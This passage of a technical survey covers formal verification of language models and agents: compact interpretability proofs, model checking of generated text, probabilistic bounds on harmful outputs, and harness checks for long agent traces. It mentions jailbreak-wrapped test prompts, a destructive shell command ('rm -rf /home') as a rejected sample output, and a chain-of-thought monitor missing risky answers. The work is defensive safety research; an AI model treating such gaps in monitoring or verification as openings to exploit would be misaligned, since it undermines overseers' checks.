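The methods described so far make little use of what a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm that the weights implement, and a verifier can use that algorithm to skip cases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this approach on transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models had one layer with one attention head, and no feed-forward part or layer normalisation.

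Gross and colleagues wanted a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a theorem that, for any model with this design, the number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. They measure the proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does.

The head has learned to attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and to copy what it attends to. If the input contains 50, 49 and two small numbers, 50 gets about 77% of the attention. If the other three numbers are all 49, 50 gets about 53%. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

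The simplest proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the model is right on (50, 7, 7, 30), (50, 12, 12, 30) and the other simple sequences that can be made from the same numbers with the same maximum and last number, it must also be right on (50, 7, 12, 30), so the program checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use the fact that the model has learned to attend more to large numbers. They group all the small enough numbers together and assume the worst member of the group each time.

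| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Small numbers grouped | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The figures are averages over 151 trained models. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third saves much less work and loses 25 points more.

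The guarantee also depends on how the program handles its worst cases. If two terms depend on the same number, minimising them separately may assume a different value of that number for each. Gross and colleagues moved most of the shared dependence into one term. Without this step, the guarantee in the last row would be 34.9%, for roughly the same amount of arithmetic.

A proof can also test an explanation. If the explanation leaves out something important, the program must use the worst case for the missing part, which weakens the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose and cites later uses of the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

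*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check explanations of small circuits inside a model. Its largest example uses a model the size of GPT-2, but the researchers built and inserted the verified circuit themselves. The proof covers only how the circuit closes quotation marks on a specified set of prompts, and the paper reports a counterexample outside that set.

### Unexplained noise

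Even in the one-layer model, the explanation isn't exact. The matrix that determines attention consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one. The rest looks like noise and has little effect on the model's answers.

That matrix is a product of several others. Gross and colleagues tried to save work by simplifying each factor separately and bounding the leftover errors. Since they had no explanation of how these errors combine, they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

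Even in a simple sum, the worst-case error can be far larger than the typical error. If 1,000 independent errors are each +0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum typically has a magnitude of about 0.3, but it can reach 10. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it includes a reason why the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that large networks often have no short explanation of this kind. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour, which would give up the guarantee.

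### One prompt, most prompts and every prompt

A certified radius covers only inputs close to one prompt. A developer who certifies 1,000 prompts still has no guarantee about a user's prompt that falls outside all of those radii.

Gross and colleagues bound the model's average accuracy over the whole input space. A guarantee of 95.31% allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, without identifying which inputs produce them. That may be acceptable if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who chooses the input needs to find only one that the model gets wrong.

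To prove that no web page can make an agent delete a database, a verifier must account for every page the agent might read. It can't run the model on each one, so it needs bounds that cover many texts at once. On GPT-2, the regions that Zhang and colleagues could certify were too small to contain more than one text.

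## Model checking the text a model can generate

A verifier can enumerate the text a model can generate without analyzing its weights. For one fixed prompt, it doesn't need to bound the network's outputs over a region of inputs, because one run of the network gives the exact probability of every possible next token. Spieker and colleagues turn these probabilities into a Markov chain and check it with PRISM. One of their two test cases is the process-planning transformer with the perfect test score.

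### A tree of prefixes

Each state of the chain is a prefix, meaning the text that the model has written so far, and each transition adds one token. Prefixes only get longer, so the chain has no loops, and PRISM can compute the probability of any outcome in one pass from the ends of the tree back to its root. The full tree is far too large to build, so four rules cut it down:

- A token with a probability below 0.5% gets no state of its own. Its probability goes to a sink, which is a state that the chain never leaves.
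- A prefix whose total probability falls below 1 in 10,000 goes to the same sink.
- A prefix that breaks the grammar of the output goes to a second sink.
- A text that is still unfinished after 20 tokens goes to a third.

The second rule keeps the tree manageable. The probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to at most 1, so at most 10,000 can survive at any depth. The rule is also strict, since a 20-token text survives only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.63.

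Let M be the model, D the chain, and φ a property of finished texts, such as "the steps are in the right order". Spieker and colleagues prove that

P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(low) + P_D(invalid) + P_D(truncated)

where the last three terms are the probabilities of ending in the three sinks. The lower bound holds because every finished text in the chain is a real output with its original probability. The upper bound allows for the possibility that everything in the sinks would have satisfied φ. If no continuation can repair a broken grammar, the "invalid" term drops out.

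### One tree by hand

Suppose a model plans how to make a part from the steps cast, mill and grind, and a plan is in the right order if it starts with casting. A cut-off of 5% per token keeps the tree small. The model starts with "cast" (0.90) or "grind" (0.06). After "cast", it continues with "mill" (0.70) or ends the plan (0.20). After "cast, mill", and also after "grind", it ends the plan with probability 0.90. The remaining probability at each step is spread over tokens below the cut-off.

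| Path | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cast, mill, end | 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.567 | Right order |
| cast, end | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.180 | Right order |
| grind, end | 0.06 × 0.90 = 0.054 | Wrong order |
| Everything else | 0.040 + 0.090 + 0.063 + 0.006 = 0.199 | Sink |

The chain gives a probability of 0.747 for the right order, so the model's true probability lies between 0.747 and 0.946. For the wrong order, it lies between 0.054 and 0.253.

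Raising the cut-off to 10% moves the "grind" branch into the sink, whose probability grows to 0.253. The chain then contains no badly ordered plan, although the model still produces one at least 5.4% of the time. A probability of zero for a violation therefore proves only that no path left in the chain contains it. A safety claim has to use the upper end of the interval, which is 0.253 here.

### Process planning

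The first real case is a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 53 tokens. It reads six features of a part, such as its geometry and tolerance, and writes a sequence of manufacturing operations. Its developers had released eight checkpoints, trained on 1% to 70% of the data. Spieker and colleagues built a chain for every test part at every checkpoint, 37,554 in all, on a laptop. These are the results for six checkpoints:

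| Training data | Test accuracy | Mean probability of a finished plan (lower bound) | Mean states per chain | Parts with at least 0.90 certified for the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 934 | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 55 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 16 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 16 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 16 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 18 | 100% |

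The last column separates checkpoints that test accuracy can't tell apart. Because it counts lower bounds, the true shares can only be higher.

The certified interval for the probability of finishing a valid plan is [0.907, 1.000] for that checkpoint and [0.974, 1.000] for the best one, so both models might finish a valid plan every time. The 9.3% left over for the first checkpoint is probability that the check could not account for, not a failure rate. On a sample of 200 parts, lowering the token cut-off to 0.01% raised the best model's lower bound only to 0.981. Spieker and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.9% to valid alternative plans that are individually too unlikely to keep. That is plausible, but the chain cannot confirm it because it holds no information about what is in the sink.

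The same caution applies to the order of operations. From the 10% checkpoint onwards, no surviving path for any test part puts its steps in the wrong order. However, the sink still holds 15.5% of the probability on average at that checkpoint and 2.6% at the best one, and these are the certified upper limits on the probability of a badly ordered plan. A developer who needs a limit of one in a million would have to explore much more of the tree.

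When a violation remains in the chain, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm can find the most likely example. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so giving each transition of probability p a length of −log p makes the most probable violating path the shortest one. For the checkpoint with the least training, the algorithm found a plan with probability 0.0035 that starts with grinding, a finishing step, before anything has shaped the part.

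The chain can also be used to calculate the chance of success when a developer draws several plans and keeps one that passes a check. If one plan is acceptable with probability P, at least one of N plans is acceptable with probability 1 − (1 − P)^N. For the weakest checkpoint at a temperature of 0.5, ten draws were almost certain to include a well-ordered plan for every part. But they included the correct (reference) plan only 56% of the time, compared with 47% for a single greedy plan.

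### Molecules

The second case is a model with 87 million parameters and about 2,700 token types that writes molecules as strings of text. Spieker and colleagues gave it 200 short prompts and used a standard chemistry program, RDKit, to decide whether each finished string describes a possible molecule. The chains averaged 13,150 states, and the largest had 37,397. On average, extracting a chain took 485 seconds and checking it took another 43.

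For the 90 prompts where the chain contained at least one valid molecule, the mean probability was 0.248 for a finished string and 0.084 for a valid molecule. About two thirds of the probability of finishing was therefore on strings that did not encode valid molecules. Checking only for completeness would miss this fault.

The intervals are wide, however. About three quarters of the probability went to the sinks, so the true probability of a valid molecule could be anywhere from 0.084 to about 0.84. Spieker and colleagues write that the model never produces a valid molecule for the other 110 prompts. Their theorem doesn't support this, because a probability of zero on the surviving paths doesn't rule out valid molecules on the paths that went to the sinks.

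### Reopening pruned branches

Expanding some of the tokens that the rules pruned can narrow a wide interval. Spieker and colleagues rank every pruned token by the probability of reaching its prefix times the probability of the token. They expand the top five, run PRISM again and repeat.

In the hand-worked tree with the 5% cut-off, suppose the largest pruned branch is "drill" after "cast", with a token probability of 0.04. The branch has a total probability of 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.036. If the model then ends the plan with probability 0.90, another 0.0324 moves from the sink to the well-ordered plans, and the interval shrinks from [0.747, 0.946] to [0.779, 0.946]. If the new plan were badly ordered, the upper end would fall instead.

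Five rounds of refinement reduced the median sink from 0.048 to 0.035 for the 30% checkpoint, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% checkpoint. Refinement works well if a few large branches hold most of the missing probability, but does little if the model spreads its probability over thousands of small branches.

### Exact answers about a truncated model

LLMChecker, an earlier tool from the same group, illustrates the problem with not having an interval. The tool, described in Gross and colleagues' work on bounded PCTL model checking, keeps the most likely tokens at each step until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, but never more than k tokens. The remaining probability goes to terminal states. A user-chosen program scores each text, for example for sentiment or similarity to a copyrighted passage, and the Storm model checker evaluates queries about the scores.

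The cut-offs rely on models putting most of their probability on a few tokens. Across 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens held about 90% of the probability on average in Google's Gemma models, while Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach 90%. In a two-token test on the smaller Gemma model, capping the choice at nine tokens reduced the chain from 9,637 states to 499 and changed the answer only from 0.005 to 0.004.

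Longer texts are harder to check. In one experiment, Mistral-7B continued the phrase "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The chain had about 255,000 states and took more than six hours to build and almost seven to check. The probability of wording that leaned male was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for wording that leaned female.

These values are exact for the truncated process but only lower bounds for the model. If each step keeps just 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the cap of 15 tokens can reduce this further. The missing two thirds could reverse the comparison, so the experiment doesn't establish that Mistral-7B itself favours male terms. The later theorem is useful mainly because it shows this gap.

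### Expanding the likeliest text first

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed cut-offs with a search that a user can stop at any time. The search starts with the interval [0, 1] for the probability that a response is acceptable. At each step it takes the most probable text it hasn't yet processed. If the text is unfinished, one run of the model supplies all its continuations. If the text is finished, a program checks whether it is acceptable. The search then adds the text's probability to the lower bound if it is acceptable, or subtracts it from the upper bound if it isn't.

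In the paper's example, a model responds to a request to list files by writing a shell command, and any command containing "rm", "chmod" or "/etc/passwd" is unacceptable. The search stops when no unresolved text has a probability above 0.08. By then it has accepted "ls -la" (0.30), "ls" (0.18) and "echo ~" (0.10), and rejected "rm -rf /home" (0.09). These results, which took eight runs of the model, show that the probability of an acceptable command is between 0.58 and 0.91.

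Once a text contains "rm", nothing that follows can make it acceptable, as with any violation of a safety property. The search can therefore reject the entire "rm" (0.12) and "chmod" (0.05) branches at their first token, which lowers the upper bound to 0.83 and saves three runs.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs. Any verifier that resolves everything more likely than ε must expand every unfinished text more likely than ε. Adding a token never makes a text more likely, so the search expands all of these texts before any others.

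The evaluation of BEAVER covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. Most prompts wrapped a request in instructions designed to break the model's safeguards. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an acceptable response is provably below 0.9, and safe if it is provably at least 0.9. The baseline sampled complete responses and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxic language, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline, with less than a quarter of the model runs. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it found 281 risky prompts, while the baseline found 52. Much of the sampling is wasted because a repeated response adds nothing to the total probability.

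The method is less decisive on insecure code, where it left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model. The responses were also short, at most 16 tokens for one task and 32 for the other two. "Safe" is a weak standard for agents because it allows up to one response in ten to be unacceptable, and an agent that deleted the wrong directory in one run out of ten would be useless.

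Wadhwa and colleagues draw the prompts at random, so they can extend the result to the distribution the prompts came from. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy test are risky for every model. They apply this figure to all three tasks in their introduction, but in their detailed results the figure that holds for every model is only 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic language.

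### Rare outputs and reasoning chains

A different search order can be better at finding rare harmful text. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute the average difference between a model's internal vectors on harmful and harmless responses, then expand the branches that point in the harmful direction. If that direction is wrong, the search finds less harmful text, but the total is still a valid lower bound because it adds up the probabilities of real outputs.

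On one request for dangerous information to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a search using about 1,000 tokens proved that the probability of a forbidden answer was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no such answer and gave an interval from 0 to 0.052 for the probability. The proof shows that the model can give a forbidden answer and supplies examples for retraining. It cannot show that the model is safe, because it gives no upper bound. The test defined "harmful" by a list of forbidden words, so the bound's meaning depends on how well that list identifies harmful answers.

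None of these searches can enumerate the thousands of tokens that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sample a chain of thought, fix it as part of the prompt and run BEAVER on the answer alone. They drew 50 chains for each of 10 prompts per task from two reasoning models. In the code task, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky for 22% of the chains with secure draft code in one model and 49% in the other. A monitor that reads only the chain would miss these cases. Each certificate applies only to the sampled chain, so any claim about all chains remains statistical.

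### Policies without memory

So far the model has answered one prompt. An agent acts repeatedly, and its environment responds. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, check this loop for agents that remember nothing. The user describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which is like a Markov chain except that the probabilities of the next state depend on an action. The tool then does the following:

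1. It writes the current state of the environment into a fresh prompt, together with the rules of the task, and queries the model.
2. It reads an action from the reply, or substitutes a default if it finds none.
3. It adds every state that this action can lead to, and repeats the first two steps for each state that is new.
4. When no new states appear, it passes the finished Markov chain to Storm.

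Storm does the same job as PRISM. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical introduction to Storm.

Gross and colleagues tried three tasks. A taxi has to reach a petrol station before its fuel runs out. On a frozen lake of 4 × 4 cells, the agent has to reach the far corner without falling into a hole, but it moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. A trader buys and sells shares and must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of each bad outcome, with small networks trained by reinforcement learning for comparison:

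| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained networks | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

All five language models are small enough to run on one ordinary computer, so their failures are weak evidence about stronger models. Two of the zeros are also less impressive than they look. DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid replies in the taxi task, so its perfect score depends partly on the default action.

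Mistral's chain on the lake has only four states, but the shortest route to the goal crosses seven cells, so the agent never reaches it. The holes leave the top row as the only four cells where an agent can stay safely. To stay there, it must always try to move up into the edge of the grid, sliding left and right forever. The proof that it never falls into a hole is correct, but a developer who specifies only safety may get a policy like this, so the specification should also require reaching the goal.

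Running the language model takes up almost all of the time. DeepSeek-R1, the smallest of the five models but the only one that reasons at length, took 15,276 seconds to cover the lake's 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. The other four took between half a second and 14 seconds for the whole lake. In the taxi task, DeepSeek-R1 took about six seconds per state, which suggests that some of its chains of thought on the lake were extremely long.

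### What the missing memory hides

Without memory, the recurrent policy r(o, h) = (a, h') has no hidden state h, and the action depends only on the current observation. The agent receives the same prompt every time it visits a given cell, so 17 prompts cover runs of any length. Storm can check "never falls in" without a limit on the number of steps, because the chain may contain loops.

An ordinary language model agent would have its 99 earlier visits in its context. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that scratchpads and reflection steps don't change this, because the agent's action still depends on the history.

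The dependence on earlier turns has measurable effects. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) labels each turn of a conversation by whether a certain behaviour occurs, then estimates how likely the behaviour is after turns with it and after turns without it. If earlier turns had no influence, the two probabilities would be equal. Averaged over the open models tested, a turn generally tended to repeat the one before. A memoryless check omits this effect, so its result doesn't carry over to the same model run with its conversation history.

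The other simplification was to remove randomness from the model's choices. Ollama, the program that ran the models, did not provide access to token probabilities, so Gross and colleagues could not compute how likely each action was. Instead, they fixed the random seed so that every prompt had one reply. Suppose a model moves left with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4 in some cell. The seeded policy always makes the same one of those moves there, and the certificate covers only that choice. A deployment that samples afresh at each step follows a different policy. With access to the probabilities, the tool could include both actions in the chain, weighted by probability, as the group has already done for random policies trained by reinforcement learning.

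*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a follow-up, deploys a small ReLU network instead of the language model. The language model writes the network's weights directly, without training. Storm checks the network's behaviour in the environment, and the language model revises the weights until the property holds. The deployed policy is fast, deterministic and identical to the one Storm checked, but it is still memoryless and can only do tasks that a small network can handle.

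### Conversations that keep their history

No published tool appears to build an exact chain like these for a language model agent that keeps its history. The chain would need a separate state for every combination of environment and context, and the verifier would need probabilities for whatever the outside world adds. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of rare harmful replies to single prompts. Extending it to conversations raises the second problem, because it requires a model of how the user responds. Some of the monitors that Dantas and colleagues survey avoid both problems by building a much smaller chain from an agent's tool calls.

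*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt at a guarantee that accounts for conversation history. An attacker may change up to five characters in each user message and sees the conversation so far before choosing the next change. The aim is a lower bound on the probability that all k turns stay safe. If every turn from every safe state stays safe with probability at least p, the bound is pᵏ. At p = 0.95, this is 0.60 after ten turns and 0.36 after twenty.

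To improve on this, Liu and colleagues convert each conversation history into a vector, group the vectors into four clusters and estimate the safety of staying in a cluster or moving between clusters. For Llama 2 7B, their bound falls from 0.36 at 5 turns to 0.13 at 10 and 0.02 at 20. In simulated attacks that escalate gradually, 55% of conversations stayed safe for 5 turns, 38% for 10 and 22% for 20.

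Part of the improvement can't be real. It relies on β, the probability that a turn stays safe and also keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. By the paper's definitions, β can't exceed p, the probability that a turn stays safe, but the reported estimates are 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p. Without the improvement, the bound for Llama 2 is 0.29 at 5 turns and 0.01 at 20.

Even the simpler bound isn't proven, because it needs the worst case over all conversations in a cluster, and the method estimates this from 100 samples per cluster. The clusters also come from harmless conversations, which may not resemble an attack. The vector is an incomplete state, since two different conversations can have nearly the same vector and lead to different replies.

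## How the length of a trace enlarges the analysis

Exhaustive checks of generated text have stopped after a few dozen tokens, while a working agent writes thousands. A longer trace enlarges the analysis in several separate ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The table shows four quantities for a model with 60 layers:

| Tokens generated | Layers in sequence | Attention scores per head and layer | Traces, with two options per token | Probability left after pruning 1% per token |
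|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,200 | 210 | 1,048,576 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 500,500 | about 10^301 | about 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 600,000 | about 50 million | about 10^3,010 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴²% |

### Depth and attention

A model can't start computing a token until it has chosen the one before, and each choice takes a pass through all L layers. Generating T tokens therefore takes L × T layers in sequence. The Lunar Lander policy had two recurrent layers, so it reached a depth of only 20 recurrent layers in ten steps. Tool outputs don't add to this depth, because the model reads all their tokens in parallel.

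Bound propagation gives looser bounds as depth grows because the looseness compounds from layer to layer. If each layer widened the computed ranges by just 1%, 600,000 layers would widen them by a factor of about 10^2,593.

Attention grows differently. In each head, the token at position t compares its query with t keys, which are its own and those of the t − 1 earlier tokens. Over the whole trace this makes

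1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2

scores per head and layer. With 64 heads in each of 60 layers, a trace of 10,000 tokens has about 192 billion scores, and each is a sum of products that a verifier has to bound. A recurrent network has a single link from each step to the next, its hidden state, so 10,000 steps have 9,999 links. Doubling the length doubles the number of links in the recurrent network but roughly quadruples the number of attention scores. That is expensive, but the model itself computes the same scores whenever it runs.

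### Branches and lost probability

The number of possible traces grows exponentially with length. If each token has b plausible options, there are bᵀ possible traces of T tokens. Real text branches less often, because many tokens have only one likely successor. But even if only one token in ten had two options and the rest had one, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible traces of 1,000 tokens.

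Each reply from the environment multiplies the number of branches a verifier must consider. Suppose an agent runs a test suite 31 times, and each time the suite can pass, fail or time out. Even if the model makes no random choices, there are 3³¹ possible sequences of results, about 600 trillion. A tool that returns free text has far more possible replies. The verifier can't discard unlikely replies as it discards unlikely tokens, because it doesn't know how probable each reply is.

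Discarding tokens can also widen the certified interval. A verifier that keeps 99% of the probability at each token has 0.99ᵀ left after T tokens. By the theorem that Spieker and colleagues prove, the lost probability can add its full amount to the interval's width. After 1,000 tokens, the interval would run from almost 0 to almost 1 and be useless. To keep 90% of the probability over 1,000 tokens, the verifier can discard only about 0.01% per token, and over 100,000 tokens only about one part in a million per token. But the less it discards, the more branches it has to follow.

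### How choosing a token limits numerical error

The figure of 600,000 layers overstates how far numerical error can propagate, because each pass ends with the choice of a discrete token. Suppose a verifier has shown that the token "list" scores between 8.1 and 8.3 and every other token scores at most 7.9. Under greedy decoding, the model then picks "list" for every input that the bounds cover. The next pass looks up the embedding of "list" in a fixed table and gets an exact vector. A recurrent policy may also choose discrete actions, but its hidden state carries ranges of possible values into the next step.

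Any uncertainty the verifier has about what a tool returned persists, because later tokens attend to that output and the uncertainty enters their keys and values from the second layer on. But once the generated tokens are settled, one parallel pass over the whole text can reproduce every score, so numerical error travels through at most 60 layers instead of 600,000.

This suggests a procedure for greedy decoding. The verifier proposes a complete output, bounds the token scores at every position in one pass, and checks that the proposed token scores highest at each one. If it does, the model must write the first proposed token, and therefore the second, and so on to the end.

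If "delete" could score as high as 8.2 in the example, its range would overlap with that of "list", and the analysis would have to branch. Each branch starts again from an exact token, so the numerical error creates extra traces. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test of a small fine-tuned model, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart at 4.3% of steps. A verifier that branched two ways at every such step would reach 43 branch points in 1,000 tokens and have to follow up to 9 trillion traces. Looser bounds would produce more overlaps and therefore more branches.

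Random sampling removes most of this benefit, because the decoder can pick another token even when one scores far higher than the rest. The verifier must therefore follow every token the decoder might pick, and any uncertainty about the scores makes the branch probabilities uncertain too.

### One finished trace and all possible traces

Most of these difficulties disappear when the trace already exists. To check that an agent never accessed data while unauthenticated, a program can read the log once, track whether the agent is authenticated, and inspect each access. The time this takes grows in proportion to the length of the log. The program doesn't need the model's weights or any assumptions about what the environment might have returned.

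Checking for errors that no formula defines is harder but still practical. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) has language models locate errors in the finished traces of research agents. Depending on the model and method, checking a trace took an average of about 5,600 to 53,000 tokens, with the lowest figure coming from a model working without an agent framework. Such a checker can overlook an error, so its approval doesn't prove that a trace is free of errors.

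A clean trace also doesn't prove that the next run will be clean. With two options per token, a 10,000-token trace is one of about 10^3,010 possible traces. If an agent met the standard of Hosseini and colleagues, which requires the property to hold on every path, nobody would need to inspect its logs for that property. Unlike checking a single trace, proving this stronger claim gets harder as the number of possible traces grows.

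### How long current traces are

Published figures usually give the number of tokens an agent processes, which can be many times the length of its trace because the agent re-reads the conversation so far on every call. Caching makes the repeated part cheaper but, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, doesn't reduce the number of tokens processed.

Suppose an agent makes k calls and each adds d tokens to the conversation. The final trace has kd tokens, but the calls together process

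d(1 + 2 + … + k) = dk(k + 1)/2

With 31 calls and 4,000 new tokens per call, the trace has 124,000 tokens and the agent processes about 2 million.

These numbers are plausible for a coding agent. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software issues, four times each. Runs often processed millions of tokens, and one they describe in detail had 31 rounds. Replaying a steadily growing conversation makes the total input grow quadratically, although they attribute the high totals to "exponential growth". Assuming steady growth, these figures roughly imply that traces on the order of 100,000 tokens were common, although many runs were shorter.

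Length is also hard to predict. When a model worked on the same issue four times, its longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its shortest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Bai and colleagues asked the models to forecast their own token use before starting. The forecasts were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. A verifier that needs a maximum length should therefore take it from a limit that the harness enforces.

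Agents have since taken on much longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which Bai and colleagues tested. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

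A horizon doesn't translate directly into tokens. METR stresses that a horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the estimated time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

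If traces grew in proportion to the horizon, each doubling of the horizon would roughly quadruple the number of attention scores and square the number of possible traces. Faster computers could keep up with the growth in attention scores for some time, but not with the growth in possible traces.

### Smaller contexts and more calls

One remedy is to replace the history with a summary of bounded length. If no call reads more than W tokens, each new token has at most W attention scores per head and layer, so the total number of scores over a long run grows in proportion to T instead of T². But the serial depth and the number of branches shrink only if different histories lead to the same summary.

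A summary can even lengthen the run, because an agent that has discarded a result may have to work it out again. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates this extra work for one task. The agent first computes a chain of n results, each from the one before. It then computes a second chain of n results, each from its predecessor and one result from the first chain. The second chain uses the first chain's results in bit-reversed order, which is found by writing each position in binary and reading the digits backwards. For n = 8 the order is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7.

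This order jumps around so much that an agent with little memory keeps having to rebuild parts of the first chain. If the context holds C results and the files hold another S, the smallest possible number of model calls is

N = Θ(n²/(C + S) + n)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The proof puts the factor between 1/32 and 4, which is a wide range. For n = 65,536 and room for 32 results in total, the agent needs somewhere between 4.2 million and 537 million calls. With files large enough to hold the whole first chain, 131,071 calls are enough.

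Shortening the context makes a verifier's work easier in some ways and harder in others. Suppose the agent has no files, each call fills the context, and the first term dominates. Halving the context then roughly doubles the number of calls. Each call has about a quarter as many attention scores, so the total falls by half, but the serial depth doubles and the number of possible traces is roughly squared. Moving the results into files avoids the extra calls, but the verifier then has to track the files as part of the agent's state.

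The formula covers only the bit-reversal task, with one step per call, and assumes that every call returns a correct result. Many tasks reuse old results much less. If every step needs only the previous answer, a small context requires no extra calls. The total input is then proportional to n if each prompt contains only that answer, but to n² if each prompt replays the whole history.

Zhao and colleagues tested this simpler pattern with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 maths problems, in which each problem used the previous answer:

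| Method | Input tokens per chain | Chains with every answer right |
|---|---|---|
| One call per problem, full history | 35,124 | 65 of 70 |
| One call per problem, needed answer only, with a checker | 3,217 | 70 of 70 |
| One call for the whole chain | 1,311 | 64 of 70 |

The short prompts did not lower the score here, though the perfect score may be due more to the checker than to the prompts. The formula does not cover the last row, because a single call performed all 16 steps. That call used the least input but gave the harness no intermediate answers to check. A verifier would have to analyse the whole chain as one long generation.

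### Segments with conditions at the joins

A verifier can also divide a run into m segments and choose conditions I₀, I₁, …, Iₘ for the start, each join, and the end. For each segment i, it proves that every run of the segment from a state satisfying Iᵢ₋₁ obeys the safety rule and ends in a state satisfying Iᵢ. If the agent starts in a state satisfying I₀, these proofs together show that the whole run obeys the safety rule.

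With two options per token, a run of 1,000 tokens has about 10^301 possible traces. If the run is split into fifty segments of 20 tokens, each segment has 1,048,576 traces from a given starting state, or about 52 million altogether. If the same condition can be used at every join between segments, it is an inductive invariant in which each step is a whole segment, and the proof covers any number of segments.

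The verifier has to check each segment from every state that satisfies the segment's starting condition. This is difficult because a state includes the context and the files, and a condition such as "all tests pass" leaves almost all of that text unconstrained. The verifier therefore has to cover many contexts that the agent would never produce. A stronger condition leaves fewer starting states but is harder to prove at the end of the previous segment.

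The verifier has less to prove if the harness tests the condition at each join. When a test fails, the harness restores the state saved at the previous join and has the agent try again, so a run can pass a join only in a state that meets the condition, whatever the model did. The verifier still has to prove that nothing unsafe happens inside a segment. Restoring a saved state can't undo a payment or recall an email, so a developer should place a join before every irreversible action.

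Zhao and colleagues work out how often such a harness should check. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong and c the cost of one check, measured in model calls. If the harness checks n steps in segments of k and always detects a wrong segment, the expected cost is

(n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

The first two factors give the number of calls needed if every segment succeeds on the first attempt, and the last is the average number of attempts per segment. In their test, GPT-6 Astra did 16 steps of arithmetic on numbers of up to 16 digits and got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. If each check counts as one call, the formula gives a total of about 34 calls for checking every step, 24 for checking every fourth step, and 38 for checking only at the end. The measured total for checking every fourth step was 24.2 calls.

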